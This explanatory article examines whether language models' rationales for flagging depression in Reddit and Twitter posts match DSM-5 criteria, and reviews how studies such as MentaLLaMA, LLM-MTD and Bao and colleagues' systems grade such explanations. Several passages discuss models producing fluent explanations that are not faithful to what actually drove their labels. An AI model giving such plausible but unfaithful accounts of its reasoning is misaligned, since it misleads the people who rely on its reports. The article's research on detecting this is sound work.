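# Do language models' reasons for flagging depression match the diagnostic criteria?

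## What the diagnostic criteria require and what a rationale can get wrong

Major depressive disorder is a mental illness whose central signs are lasting low mood and loss of interest or pleasure. Clinicians diagnose it by interview, and many use the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's handbook. The fifth edition, DSM-5, was published in 2013 and its text revision, DSM-5-TR, in 2022.

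For more than a decade, computer scientists have also looked for signs of depression in what people write on social media. Early programs only labeled a post or a user as depressed or not depressed. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can add a rationale, a few sentences giving the reasons for the label. A typical rationale names symptoms, cites words in the post and concludes that the writer may be depressed. It usually reads well, but to check whether it is right, a reader needs the diagnostic criteria, the post and some evidence of how the model arrived at its label.

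### The rule for a major depressive episode

DSM-5 defines an episode first and the disorder afterwards. Criterion A, as it appears in UpToDate's *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024), a reprint from a reference service for clinicians, has nine symptoms:

1. depressed mood for most of the day, by the person's own account or as others see it (in children and adolescents, irritability can take its place)
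2. a marked loss of interest or pleasure in all or nearly all activities
3. a significant change in weight without dieting, or a change in appetite
4. sleeping too little or too much
5. psychomotor agitation or retardation, meaning restlessness or slowing that other people can observe
6. fatigue or loss of energy
7. feelings of worthlessness, or excessive or inappropriate guilt
8. trouble thinking or concentrating, or indecisiveness
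9. recurrent thoughts of death, recurrent suicidal thoughts, a specific suicide plan or an attempt

Most of these count only if they occur nearly every day. Thoughts of death need only recur, and a single attempt is enough.

Criterion A requires at least five of nine symptoms to be present in the same two weeks and to mark a change from how the person was before. At least one must be a core symptom, either depressed mood or loss of interest. Of the 256 possible combinations of five or more symptoms, 29 include neither core symptom. For example, someone with insomnia, fatigue, poor appetite, poor concentration and visible agitation has five symptoms but does not meet Criterion A.

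Criterion B requires clinically significant distress or impairment, at work, in social life or elsewhere. Criterion C excludes episodes that are the direct effect of a substance or another medical condition. Criteria A to C together define the episode. A diagnosis of major depressive disorder also requires that no psychotic disorder, such as schizophrenia, explains the episode better (Criterion D), and that the person has never had a manic or hypomanic episode, a spell of abnormally high mood and energy that would point to bipolar disorder (Criterion E). According to a note in the criteria, normal grief after bereavement, financial ruin or another loss can look much the same as a depressive episode, so clinicians have to judge whether one is present as well.

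DSM-5-TR seems to have left the criteria for a major depressive episode unchanged, but it revised one criterion for the disorder. *Clinically Important changes to criteria sets in DSM-5-TR*, an online supplement to a journal article, has no entry for the nine symptoms or for Criteria B and C, but lists a revised Criterion D. The new wording separates episodes that are part of schizoaffective disorder from episodes on top of another psychotic disorder, which may now warrant an additional depressive diagnosis. The remark in UpToDate's reprint that the criteria did not change is therefore not quite right for the disorder. The difference hardly matters for judging a rationale about a Reddit post.

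Imprecise versions of the rule do more harm, and they appear in the research literature. A model that followed either of the following two exactly would misapply DSM-5. *Understanding Depressive Symptoms and Psychosocial Stressors on Twitter* (Mowery, Smith and colleagues, 2017) describes the disorder as depressed mood and loss of interest together, plus one or more further symptoms. This is too strict, because DSM-5 requires only one of those two core symptoms, and too lax, because DSM-5 requires at least five symptoms in total and this version accepts three. *Depression Detection on Social Media with Large Language Models* (Lan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) keeps the five symptoms and the two weeks but omits the core-symptom condition, which allows the 29 combinations above.

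### What a single post can show

People can report most of the nine symptoms themselves, so a post can contain evidence of them. Psychomotor change is harder to establish from a post because DSM-5 does not count merely feeling restless or slowed down. The writer would have to report what someone else had noticed.

A symptom's frequency and duration are harder to establish than its presence. "I can't sleep" could refer to one night or to a year. Some writers give a time span, but a rationale needs one for every symptom it counts, and the spans have to overlap.

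Posts also tend to mention few symptoms. Mowery and colleagues had annotators sort 9,300 tweets that each contained a word such as "tired" or "hopeless", using nine categories for symptoms and twelve for stressful circumstances. Fewer than 2% of the tweets received more than one category. Tweets were limited to 140 characters at the time, but even the longer Reddit posts in *ReDSM5* (Bao, Pérez and Parapar, 2025) average fewer than two symptoms each.

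Posts often show distress clearly. Impairment is less clear unless the writer mentions missing work or dropping out of a course. A post almost never includes what a clinician would need to check the exclusions, such as thyroid results, a list of medicines, or a manic episode years ago. The lack of this information is not evidence that other causes are absent. A careful rationale can therefore usually point to evidence of one or two symptoms, but there is hardly ever enough to conclude that the writer is having a depressive episode.

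### The PHQ-9 and the BDI-II

Researchers often label posts with questionnaire items instead of the DSM-5 criteria, and two questionnaires are common. The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) has one item for each of the nine symptoms. Beck's *BDI-II* (1996), the second edition of the Beck Depression Inventory, has 21 items, and for each one the patient picks from a set of graded statements. Both cover the past two weeks and differ from DSM-5 in ways that can change whether a symptom counts.

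| | DSM-5 | PHQ-9 | BDI-II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Nearly every day, for most symptoms | More than half the days | Graded statements, no count of days |
| Appetite and weight | Either | Appetite only | Appetite only |
| Restlessness and slowing | Either, if others can observe it | Either, by self-report | Restlessness only, by self-report |
| Thinking | Concentration or indecision | Concentration only | An item for each |
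| Death and suicide | Recurrent thoughts, a plan or an attempt | Thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm, however rare | Thoughts of or wishes for suicide |
| Impairment | Distress or impairment required | A separate question outside the score | No item |

The PHQ-9's looser frequency threshold was deliberate. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, report that moving from "nearly every day" to "more than half the days" raised sensitivity, the share of true cases the questionnaire catches, from 37% to 73%, with specificity still at 94%. The PHQ-9 omits little of the DSM-5 content. Shunmugasundaram, Rutherford and colleagues (2020), in *What are the optimal measures to identify anxiety and depression*, compared twelve depression questionnaires with eleven topics adapted from DSM-5 and judged that the PHQ-9 covered nine, leaving out weight change and indecisiveness.

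A high PHQ-9 score is not a diagnosis. Kroenke and colleagues expect the clinician to rule out physical causes, normal bereavement and a history of mania first. In their own study, 580 patients also had an interview with a mental health professional. Of these, 103 scored 10 or more, the usual cut-off, but only 36 of the 103 had major depression, so some further check is necessary.

The BDI-II departs further from the DSM-5 criteria, with items on past failure, feelings of punishment, crying, irritability and loss of interest in sex, none of which is a separate DSM-5 symptom of depression in adults. According to the National Child Traumatic Stress Network's *Beck Depression Inventory-Second Edition*, clinicians use it to measure severity, not to diagnose, although its makers revised it in 1996 to bring it closer to the DSM criteria of the time. The Network also summarises a study in which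 ten experts gave low relevance ratings to past failure, punishment and loss of interest in sex. In *Observer-Independent Assessment of Content Overlap in Mental Health Questionnaires*, Böke, Hacker and colleagues (2025) found punishment in none of the six other adult depression scales they examined.

Whether a rationale is right can therefore depend on the standard used to judge it. Of the 1,484 posts in ReDSM5, 392 had come up as relevant under the BDI-II, but the psychologist found no DSM-5 symptom in any of them.

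### One post, two rationales

Take an invented post:

> I was awake till four again, same as most nights this month. Lying there I keep going back to two years ago, when my sister was suicidal. She's doing well now. Thursday was band practice and it's still the best part of my week, so I haven't lost interest in everything.

A sound rationale might run like this:

> The writer lies awake until four on most nights, which is evidence of the sleep symptom, though "most nights" may fall short of "nearly every day". The suicidal thoughts were the sister's, two years ago. The writer still enjoys band practice, which counts against loss of interest. One possible symptom is not enough for a depressive episode, and the post has no information on daily functioning or other causes.

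And a fluent one like this:

> The writer meets the DSM-5 criteria for major depression. The post describes recurrent suicidal thoughts and a loss of interest in music, which the writer used to enjoy. Restless nights suggest psychomotor agitation, and the writer expresses a deep sense of worthlessness throughout.

Read on its own, the fluent version would probably be more convincing than the other, because it is shorter, is worded more confidently and uses the right vocabulary.

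### Three things that "faithful" can mean

It is tempting to call the first rationale faithful and the second unfaithful, but the word covers three separate properties.

*Alignment with criteria* means that the symptoms a rationale names are recognised diagnostic symptoms, correctly understood. The fluent rationale does fairly well on this, since everything it names is on the DSM-5 list. *Grounding in the post* means that the post contains the evidence the rationale cites, and the fluent rationale fails this almost completely. *Faithfulness to the decision* means that the stated reasons are what led the model to its label. We can't check this for either rationale just by reading it.

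Researchers confuse grounding with faithfulness. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites another survey that counts a divergence between a model's output and the user's input as a failure of faithfulness. That divergence is a grounding problem and has no bearing on whether the model's stated reasoning matches its internal process.

Rationales also differ in plausibility, which is how convincing they are to a reader, whether or not they are true. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate plausibility from faithfulness to the decision and describe how a system's explanations can be plausible without being faithful. A developer can attach a text generator to a classifier and train the generator on explanations that people wrote. The generator learns to produce text that resembles a good human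 explanation, but nothing in the set-up ties that text to the classifier's reasons. In their worst case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a convincing but false explanation for the real basis of the prediction.

The three properties come apart in every direction. Suppose a model labels the invented post "depressed" merely because the word "suicidal" occurs in it.

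- "The writer has lost interest in nearly all activities" names a DSM-5 symptom correctly. The post contradicts it, and it had no part in the label.
- "The writer keeps going back to the past, which is a symptom of depression" has support in the post. Dwelling on the past is not one of the nine symptoms, though, and it had no part in the label either.

Suppose instead that the label came from a mistaken inference that the writer feels punished. A rationale that reported this inference would be faithful to the decision, but the reason would be a bad one, because nothing in the post suggests punishment and DSM-5 doesn't list feeling punished as a symptom of depression. Such a rationale would also be the most useful of these to a developer, because it exposes the model's mistake.

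Faithfulness to the decision is the hardest of the three to check. A clinician can check alignment against the manual, and anyone can compare a rationale with the post, but no one can observe a model's reasons directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, points out that researchers have to use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions about the same explanations.

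### The errors

The fluent rationale contains six kinds of error, and it is useful to have a name for each.

The worthlessness is *invented evidence*, because nothing in the post corresponds to it. Psychomotor agitation is the *wrong symptom*. The post does mention bad nights, but they are evidence of a sleep problem, and lying awake is not restlessness that others can observe.

The suicidal thoughts are a case of *wrong person or time* on both counts, because the sister had them two years ago. Either fact alone would rule them out as a current symptom of the writer. Lan and colleagues' prompt asks the model for states "of the author", which guards against counting another person's symptoms, but it does not ask when the author was in those states.

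The claim of loss of interest is a case of *ignored negation*, because the post contains the phrase "haven't lost interest". Such a sentence is a hard negative, meaning that it resembles evidence of a symptom but isn't. Hard negatives are common when people search for symptoms by keyword. In Mowery and colleagues' tweets, 72% of the annotations were labeled no evidence of depression, and one of the examples is a remark about an economic depression.

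A rationale can also fail by *omission*. Here, the rationale never names poor sleep, the only symptom that the post supports. Leaving out evidence against a symptom, such as the pleasure in band practice, is also an omission.

The last error is the *leap from symptom to diagnosis*. The rationale includes the claim that the DSM-5 criteria are met, but nothing about impairment or other causes. It also lists only four symptoms, and the criteria require five. Lan and colleagues observe that people without depression sometimes write posts with depressive symptoms too, so they prefer to judge a user's whole history.

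An *unsupported rationale* names a symptom or fact without adequate evidence in the post. A model produces one when it invents evidence, names the wrong symptom, assigns a symptom to the wrong person or time, or ignores negation. Omitting a symptom and leaping to a diagnosis are different errors, because either can occur even when the post supports every symptom the rationale names.

### How researchers score rationales

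The simplest scores compare the model's list of symptoms with a psychologist's. Suppose the psychologist marks only poor sleep in the invented post. The fluent rationale lists four other symptoms and scores zero. If the model adds poor sleep to its list, one of its five symptoms is right.

- Precision, the share of reported symptoms that are right, is 1/5 = 0.20.
- Recall, the share of true symptoms that the rationale finds, is 1/1 = 1.00.
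- F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.20 × 1.00 / (0.20 + 1.00) = 0.33.

Recall can be perfect even when four-fifths of the symptoms a rationale lists are wrong. A model can raise recall by reporting more symptoms, so recall without precision is a poor measure of unsupported rationales.

An F-score can also measure agreement between two annotators without treating either as the standard. Mowery and colleagues found overall F-scores between 76% and 81% for pairs of annotators, but only between 38% and 60% for depressed mood. Most tweets showed no sign of depression, and easy agreement on those raised the overall scores. Averages over symptoms in later studies can also hide low scores for individual symptoms.

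Lists do not capture wording, so researchers also use embedding similarity. A program turns each text into an embedding, a long row of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. In Böke and colleagues' example, the embedding of "I have trouble concentrating" should be closer to that of "I find it hard to focus" than to that of "I feel sad". Researchers then measure how close the embedding of a model's rationale is to that of an expert's.

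Closeness between embeddings is a rough guide to clinical meaning. Böke and colleagues grouped 180 items from adult depression questionnaires by their embeddings and compared the groups with the symptoms that experts had assigned. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the embeddings scored 0.371, while agreement between experts scored 0.819. GPT-3.5, an older language model, scored 0.694 when instructed to sort the items. In rationales, "the writer has lost interest in music" and "the writer has not lost interest in music" can easily have close embeddings because they share a subject and nearly all their words, although one is the error and the other the correction.

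An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's rationale against written instructions. It can, in principle, detect negation, and it costs far less than a psychologist, but its scores depend heavily on what the instructions reward. Bao and colleagues' judge, for instance, scores clarity alongside clinical accuracy and coverage, so a fluent rationale would score well on clarity even if it got every symptom wrong. A judge that receives the expert's rationale but not the post cannot directly check whether the model's rationale is grounded in the post. A judge that receives only texts cannot examine the computation behind the label, so even a perfect score doesn't show that the rationale is faithful to the model's decision.

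## The first graded explanations: ChatGPT and MentaLLaMA

*Towards Interpretable Mental Health Analysis with Large Language Models* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) provided the first expert-checked grades for language models' rationales about mental health posts. It compared explanations from gpt-3.5-turbo, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, with those from curie-instruct-beta, a weaker 13-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's InstructGPT-3. Both models are now several generations old, so their scores are only of historical interest, but later projects adapted the grading scheme.

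### ChatGPT's explanations in 2023

Yang and colleagues told each model to consider the emotions in a post, answer yes or no to whether the poster was likely to suffer from "very severe" depression, and then explain its reasoning step by step. They did not mention DSM-5 or list symptoms, so any symptoms in the explanations came from the model's general training.

They graded 163 explanations by ChatGPT, 121 with a correct label and 42 with a wrong one. They also graded InstructGPT-3's explanations for the same 121 posts, which it had also labeled correctly. All the posts came from the Depression_Reddit (DR) dataset, according to the project's README file on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software.

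"Correct" here means only that the model's answer matched the label in DR. Those labels are weak, meaning they come from an indirect clue, such as the forum where a post appeared, rather than a clinical reading of each post. Pirina and Çöltekin (2018), whose paper *Identifying Depression on Reddit* is the source of the dataset, warned that a poor choice of data can lead to misleading conclusions.

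ChatGPT very rarely declined to label a post because it had too little evidence or conflicted with OpenAI's content policy. Yang and colleagues left these replies out, and their grading gave no credit for "not enough evidence," even though that is often the answer closest to DSM-5.

Three doctoral students scored each explanation from 0 to 3 on four criteria, and a domain expert then checked the scores. The project's domain experts were also doctoral students, in quantitative psychology, and Yang and colleagues mention no clinician. Fluency covers readability and grammar. Reliability, the criterion closest to grounding, covers whether the explanation sticks to the facts of the post and reasons properly from them to the label. Completeness is how much of the relevant content the explanation covers. The overall score combines these three, and an explanation can get a 3 overall only if it gets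 a 3 on each.

For reliability, the graders also had a list of symptoms ranked by importance. Suicidal thoughts came first, then self-harm and guilt, long-term loss of interest, and problems with appetite and sleep. The list included hypersexuality and frigidity, which are not among the nine DSM-5 symptoms. It did not name depressed mood, a core symptom, though graders may have counted it under "other symptoms".

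Yang and colleagues published the scores mostly as box plots, so the values below are approximate. The second number in each cell is Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement between graders, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| | ChatGPT, correct label (121) | ChatGPT, wrong label (42) | InstructGPT-3, correct label (121) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Mean almost 3.0; 0.95 | Similar; 0.91 | Mean below 1.0; 0.55 |
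| Reliability | Mean above 2.7; 0.58 | More than half below 1.0; 0.34 | Mostly unreliable; 0.58 |
| Completeness | Mean above 2.5; 0.40 | Mean below 2.0; 0.38 | Mean below 0.5; 0.63 |
| Overall | Mean above 2.5; 0.38 | No mean given; 0.28 | No mean given; 0.62 |

InstructGPT-3 did badly largely because it often gave a label with no explanation. More than half of ChatGPT's explanations of wrong labels scored below 1 for reliability, but they were about as fluent as its explanations of correct labels, so a reader could not have told the two groups apart by the quality of the prose.

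Part of that gap probably comes from the grading criterion. Graders judged how well an explanation supported the label, and it is hard to make a reliable case for a wrong label. Some of the 42 labels may also have been right, because the labels in DR are weak.

Yang and colleagues report that the graders agreed on 96.6% of the ChatGPT evaluations, but this overstates their agreement because two matching scores out of three were enough. Three people choosing at random among four scores would produce such a match 62.5% of the time. Kappa is more informative. For reliability, it drops from 0.58 on explanations for correct labels to 0.34 on explanations for wrong labels, which most need checking.

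### Automatic scores and typical mistakes

Human grading is slow, so Yang and colleagues tested whether automatic measures could replace it. BLEU and ROUGE count shared words, BERT-score compares embeddings, and BART-score measures how likely the language model BART is to produce one text from another. BART-score correlated best with the human grades of ChatGPT's explanations, though only moderately. For InstructGPT-3's explanations, BART-score's correlation with the reliability grades was only 0.20, compared with 0.48 for BERT-score and 0.06 for BLEU. A measure that uses GPT-3 as the scorer had a correlation of −0.32.

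The best measure therefore depended on which model had written the explanations. Even a correlation of 0.48 accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the human grades. That figure may also overstate how well BERT-score measures explanation quality, because many of InstructGPT-3's outputs contained no explanation and were easy to recognise as bad.

In their error analysis, Yang and colleagues trace ChatGPT's mistakes to two main causes. One is the length of the posts. Those it labeled wrongly averaged 335 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 203 for the others, and its explanations tended to miss relevant parts of them. The other is poor reasoning, possibly from a lack of knowledge about mental health. In their example, from a dataset on stress, a poster indignantly quotes a girl who can't leave her unfaithful boyfriend. ChatGPT's explanation is fluent but makes the wrong-person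 error, assigning the girl's distress to the poster and concluding that the poster is severely stressed.

ChatGPT's labels were also unstable. Its F1 score on DR, averaged over the two labels, was 78.7% when Yang and colleagues asked about "very severe" depression, 82.4% with "any" and 74.4% with "some". The posts were the same, so the change in wording must have flipped some of the answers. They ran this test without asking for explanations, but ChatGPT would presumably have written a fluent one for either answer, citing the post and not the wording of the question. This hints that its explanations may be unfaithful to its decisions, a problem the four criteria could not have caught.

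### Where MentaLLaMA's explanations came from

Several of the same researchers then built MentaLLaMA, an open model that anyone could download (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2023). They put together a dataset of 105,000 examples called IMHI (Interpretable Mental Health Instruction). Each example consists of a post, a question about it, and an answer with a label and an explanation. They used about 72,000 of the examples to train LLaMA 2, a family of open models from Meta, and kept the rest for validation and testing.

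The posts come from ten existing datasets for eight tasks, such as detecting stress, loneliness or the cause of someone's distress. Only about 2,800 of the 105,000 examples come from the two datasets devoted to depression. More than half of all the examples come from one dataset whose five labels are depression, suicide, anxiety, bipolar disorder and none of these.

These datasets had labels but not the detailed explanations that the researchers needed, so they produced those in three steps:

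1. An expert in quantitative psychology wrote 350 explanations, 35 for each dataset.
2. For each remaining post, the researchers gave ChatGPT an instruction, two of the expert's examples for every possible label, the post and its existing label.
3. ChatGPT wrote an explanation of that label.

Here, ChatGPT received the label and wrote an explanation to support it, so it did not have to decide anything. MentaLLaMA then learned to produce labels and explanations in the same style. Jacovi and Goldberg warned about a similar arrangement, in which a generator learns to imitate good explanations, but most of the examples here came from another language model. High grades for such text are evidence that it is plausible and perhaps grounded, but not that it is faithful to the decision.

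Yang and colleagues ran three automatic checks on the whole dataset. The first, for correctness, measured how often ChatGPT agreed with the label it was given. ChatGPT sometimes replied that the label was wrong, as it did for a tweet about pregnancy tests labeled PTSD. Experts reviewed these cases and rewrote them where necessary. Its replies agreed with more than 90% of the labels in seven of the ten datasets, but with fewer than 70% in T-SID, a Twitter dataset with weak labels. This agreement is not strong evidence that the labels are right, because the researchers had instructed ChatGPT to explain them, not to question them.

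To check consistency, they trained a small classifier to predict the label from the explanation alone. It scored above 93.5% F1 on every dataset, so the explanations are clearly consistent with their labels. But the classifier wasn't given the post, so an explanation full of invented symptoms would pass this check as easily as a sound one.

The third check used BART-score to compare ChatGPT's explanations with the expert's 350 explanations. ChatGPT's explanations were closer to the expert's when it received examples, and closer still when it also received the label. The researchers acknowledge that BART-score correlates only moderately with human judgement.

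### Consistency, reliability and professionality

Three doctoral students in quantitative psychology graded a random 200 of the explanations, about 0.2% of the dataset. They scored each one on three criteria and gave it an overall score. In *MentalGLM Series*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2024) later had two psychology experts apply the same criteria to explanations of Chinese posts.

| Score | Consistency | Reliability | Professionality |
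|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not fit the label | Completely unreliable, for example with non-existent symptoms | No supporting evidence, or highly critical symptoms missing |
| 1 | Fits the label, but reads poorly and has several errors | Partly reliable, with wrong reasoning from real facts | A little evidence, with more critical symptoms missing |
| 2 | Fits the label, with a few minor errors | Mostly reliable, with non-critical mistakes | Several pieces of evidence, with less critical symptoms missing |
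| 3 | Fits the label, fluent and free of errors | Completely reliable | All the relevant evidence in the post |

Consistency measures whether the explanation supports its own label and reads well, regardless of whether the label is right. Reliability measures how well the explanation is grounded in the post, so an invented symptom should lower the score sharply. Professionality is the criterion closest to the DSM-5 list, because graders check the explanation against a set of depressive symptoms that the experts based on the PHQ-9.

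That set ranks symptoms differently from DSM-5. Suicidal thoughts, thoughts of self-harm, low mood and guilt count as highly critical. Loss of interest is in the less critical group, with fatigue and changes in appetite, sleep, concentration and psychomotor activity, although it is one of the two core symptoms in DSM-5. The set also includes changes in sexual desire. Graders do not check for the two-week period, the minimum of five symptoms, impairment or other causes, so an explanation can get full marks for professionality even if its diagnosis is unjustified.

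Professionality also behaves like recall, because explanations lose points for leaving out symptoms but not for wrongly adding them. If the fluent rationale about the band player also mentioned poor sleep, it would earn a 3 on a literal reading of the scale, despite its four unsupported symptoms. Those symptoms would lower its reliability score, though, and its overall score would be 0, because the overall score is 0 whenever consistency or reliability is 1 or lower. The overall scale also has a gap, since an explanation that scores 2 on all three criteria fits none of its four levels.

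Most of ChatGPT's 200 explanations scored above 2.5 for consistency and above 2.0 for reliability. The sample came from all ten datasets, so none of the scores is specific to depression, and the students apparently used a list of depressive symptoms to grade explanations of loneliness or exam stress too. That makes the professionality scores hard to interpret.

The researchers then graded 200 random outputs from MentaLLaMA's 13-billion-parameter version in the same way, and the average score was above 2.2 on every criterion. Consistency and reliability were about as good as ChatGPT's, but professionality was much lower, which the researchers attributed to a lack of specialist knowledge. The random sample had the advantage of including outputs with wrong labels. It must have contained some, since this version had an F1 of 85.7% on DR and only 52.6% on the other depression dataset, but the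 researchers did not report scores for those outputs separately.

The README on Ecosyste.ms has a sample answer from a larger version of MentaLLaMA, about a post by someone who feels dead inside and numb, with no fear, anger or sadness left. The answer is that the poster suffers from depression, because numbness is a common symptom and feeling dead inside suggests hopelessness. The post does mention numbness, which isn't named among the nine symptoms, though a clinician might well connect it with low mood or loss of pleasure. The answer jumps from symptom to diagnosis. The training encouraged this, because every post in the depression datasets came with the question of whether the poster suffers from depression.

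### LLM-MTD and its 100 correct posts

Chen and Lin (2025), in *Generating Medically-Informed Explanations for Depression Detection using LLMs*, trained one language model, LLM-MTD, to both label posts and write explanations. It writes an explanation only when it has labeled a post as depressed. Three annotators with a background in psychology scored its explanations from 1 to 5 for 100 posts that it had correctly labeled as depressed. They also scored the output of a rule-based system that lists depression-related keywords and reports how negative the post is.

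| Criterion | What annotators judged | LLM-MTD | Keyword system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Whether the explanation accurately reflects the post and its possible link to depression | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Completeness | Whether it justifies the label sufficiently from medical knowledge | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Medical accuracy | Whether it agrees with established criteria or symptoms | 4.6 | 3.0 |

Relevance roughly corresponds to grounding, and medical accuracy to alignment with criteria, so LLM-MTD appears to have done well on both. But Chen and Lin give no figures for agreement between annotators, and they do not name the underlying language model or the source of the explanations they trained it on. They also report an accuracy of 88.2% and a precision of 87.0%, but the values calculated from their table of right and wrong predictions are 92.0% and 81.6%.

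One of their own sample explanations is for a post about constant worry and an inability to relax, which the dataset labels as depressed. LLM-MTD's explanation cites excessive worry and restlessness as signs of "anxiety and depressive disorders". Worry is not a DSM-5 symptom of depression, and DSM-5 requires observable agitation, not just a restless mind. So the label counts as correct and the explanation is mostly grounded in the post, but the reasons do not match the criteria.

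The sample of 100 contains no false alarms, the cases in which a convincing explanation can do the most harm. In Chen and Lin's table, 35 of the model's 190 positive labels were wrong. Each of those 35 posts would have come with an explanation of why the writer might be depressed, but nobody graded those explanations. Yang and colleagues' results for ChatGPT suggest that they could have scored far lower than the graded ones. A psychiatrist's later audit of a different set of explanations did include some for wrong decisions.

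False alarms would also make up a larger share of the flagged users in a realistic population. Chen and Lin drew their data from RSDD, a Reddit dataset described in *Depression and Self-Harm Risk Assessment in Online Forums* (Yates, Cohan and Goharian, 2017). RSDD has 9,210 users who reported a diagnosis of depression and 107,274 who did not. A fifth of the cases in Chen and Lin's table are depressed, compared with 8% of the users in RSDD. With the same error rates, LLM-MTD would flag about 7,100 of the diagnosed users in RSDD and 4,700 of the others, so two in five explanations would be about someone with no reported diagnosis.

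Grading explanations only for positive labels also doesn't test whether a model can explain why a post is *not* evidence of depression. A model that ignores negation, or attributes a sister's symptoms to the writer, makes most of its mistakes on posts that this grading excludes.

The comparison with the keyword system is also a weak test. That system produces a list of words and a sentiment score, which could hardly do well on a criterion like "sufficient justification" because they don't make an argument. Annotators could also tell from the format which system had produced each text, and polished prose may have raised the scores for LLM-MTD.

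Keyword matching is even harder on RSDD. To stop programs from finding diagnosed users by keyword, Yates and colleagues removed every post by those users that contained a depression-related term or appeared in a mental health forum. A broad word list might still pick up "hopeless" or "exhausted", but the most obvious terms are gone. Chen and Lin's result therefore shows that LLM-MTD writes better explanations than a keyword system that had few obvious terms to match. The same language model without the extra training, or a psychologist's own explanations, would have been a much tougher comparison.

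## Two system designs: explaining after the decision or along with it

If one program picks the label and another writes the explanation, the second may have no access to what determined the label. If a single model does both, the explanation at least comes from the same computation, though it can still be false. In *Explainable Depression Symptom Detection in Social Media*, Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2023) built systems of both kinds and compared them on the same Reddit posts. The journal version came out in September 2024, before the three researchers made ReDSM5.

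The systems label a post positive if it contains information about any of the 21 BDI-II symptoms. They do not name the symptom or diagnose depression. For positive posts only, they also give an extractive explanation, which quotes words from the post as evidence instead of composing a new account.

### One sentence through both pipelines

In the separate design, a classifier first labels each post positive or negative. Bao and colleagues tried three classifiers: BERT, a language model widely used for sorting text; MentalBERT, a version of BERT trained on mental health forums; and T5, which turns one text into another. Only positive posts go to a second model, a T5 explainer trained on positive posts and the passages that annotators had marked in them. For a post in one of the paper's examples, the explainer returns the sentence "I absolutely hate myself".

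In the joint design, one model receives the words "explain symptom post:" followed by the post, and writes its decision and explanation together, such as "positive explanation: I absolutely hate myself". Bao and colleagues trained T5 and BART this way and call the resulting models WT5 and WBART.

The output is the same, but the separate explainer has only the post and the implicit information that the classifier labeled it positive. It does not receive the classifier's score or any record of which words raised it. The explainer looks for the passage that an annotator would have marked, regardless of what the classifier reacted to. Swapping BERT for MentalBERT should therefore leave the explanation unchanged for any post that both label positive.

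In the joint design, the label and the explanation come from one set of weights and one pass over the post, so they could be linked. Training does not require a link, because it rewards the right label and the annotator's passage, and a model could get these from different features of the post. The label also comes first in the output, so the written explanation cannot have led to it. Testing for a link requires experiments that change the post or the stated reasons and observe the label.

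A chatbot that gives its own verdict and reasons is also a joint design. Qin, Chen and colleagues propose such a system, with diagnostic criteria in the prompt, in *Explainable and Interactive LLMs-Augmented Depression Detection in Social Media*. But Lee, Han and Woo (2026) caution in *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model* that models' explanations of their own depression assessments are often unfaithful and may reflect only part of the reasoning.

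### Labels and quoted evidence

The positive posts came from two datasets in which annotators had marked spans, the stretches of words that count as evidence. BDI-Sen supplied 357 posts and PsySym 752, and the researchers added 1,998 control posts. They trained and tested on each dataset separately, trained on one and tested on the other, and trained and tested on a mixture of both. The mixed test set had 223 positive posts and 1,112 controls.

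They also tested five conversational models, giving each one 30 positive and 30 control examples in the prompt. One, MentalMistral, was a Mistral model they had trained further on their own symptom data. The table shows the main results from the mixed test. Token F1 measures how much the words in an explanation overlap with the annotators' span.

| System | Design | Accuracy | Positive posts found (of 223) | ROUGE | Token F1 |
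|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WT5 | Joint | 0.95 | 209 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| WBART | Joint | 0.94 | 211 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| T5 + T5 | Separate | 0.95 | 206 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| BERT + T5 | Separate | 0.95 | 211 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| MentalBERT + T5 | Separate | 0.96 | 211 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| GPT-3.5 | Joint, by prompt | 0.91 | 200 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| MentaLLaMA | Joint, by prompt | 0.77 | 191 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| MentalMistral | Joint, by prompt | 0.88 | 191 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

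Bao and colleagues call the accuracy column "micro-F1", which is the same as accuracy when every post gets one yes-or-no answer. The figures are less impressive than they look, because a system that labeled every post negative would score 0.83.

The joint models' explanations were slightly closer to the annotators' spans here. The gap was wider on PsySym alone, where the joint models scored 0.47 and 0.51 and all three separate systems scored 0.38. On BDI-Sen alone, the separate systems did better, scoring 0.54 to 0.60 against 0.48 for both joint models. The five systems' average Token F1 across all five combinations of training and test data ranged only from 0.39 to 0.42. Bao and colleagues conclude that joint systems often explain better, but the evidence for a general advantage is weak. The scores also measure only agreement with annotators, so they can't show which design's explanations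 are more faithful to the decision.

GPT-3.5 scored low because most of the excerpts it quoted were not the ones that the annotators had marked. Invented quotations had little effect, since only 1.5% of its explanations failed to match the post exactly. Some of its choices were probably defensible, because the prompt asked for a single excerpt and a long post may contain good evidence that no annotator marked.

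Systems can also label posts well without finding the annotators' evidence. When Bao and colleagues trained on BDI-Sen and tested on PsySym, MentalBERT found 144 of the 151 positive posts, with an accuracy of 0.92, but its explainer's Token F1 was only 0.10. PsySym posts are about four times as long and usually have one marked sentence, which makes a match harder. Explanations also needed more training data than labels did. In the mixed setting, every trained system passed 0.9 on labels with 200 examples. Explanation scores with 100 examples were about half those with the full training set, and when the researchers added data from a third source, the scores kept improving until about 2,000 examples.

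### Three graders and 209 posts

Two psychologists and a speech therapist graded WT5's explanations for 209 posts from the mixed test. They marked an explanation relevant if it corresponded to the post and gave information about the writer's state that related to a depressive symptom. If a post had several explanations, only one had to be relevant.

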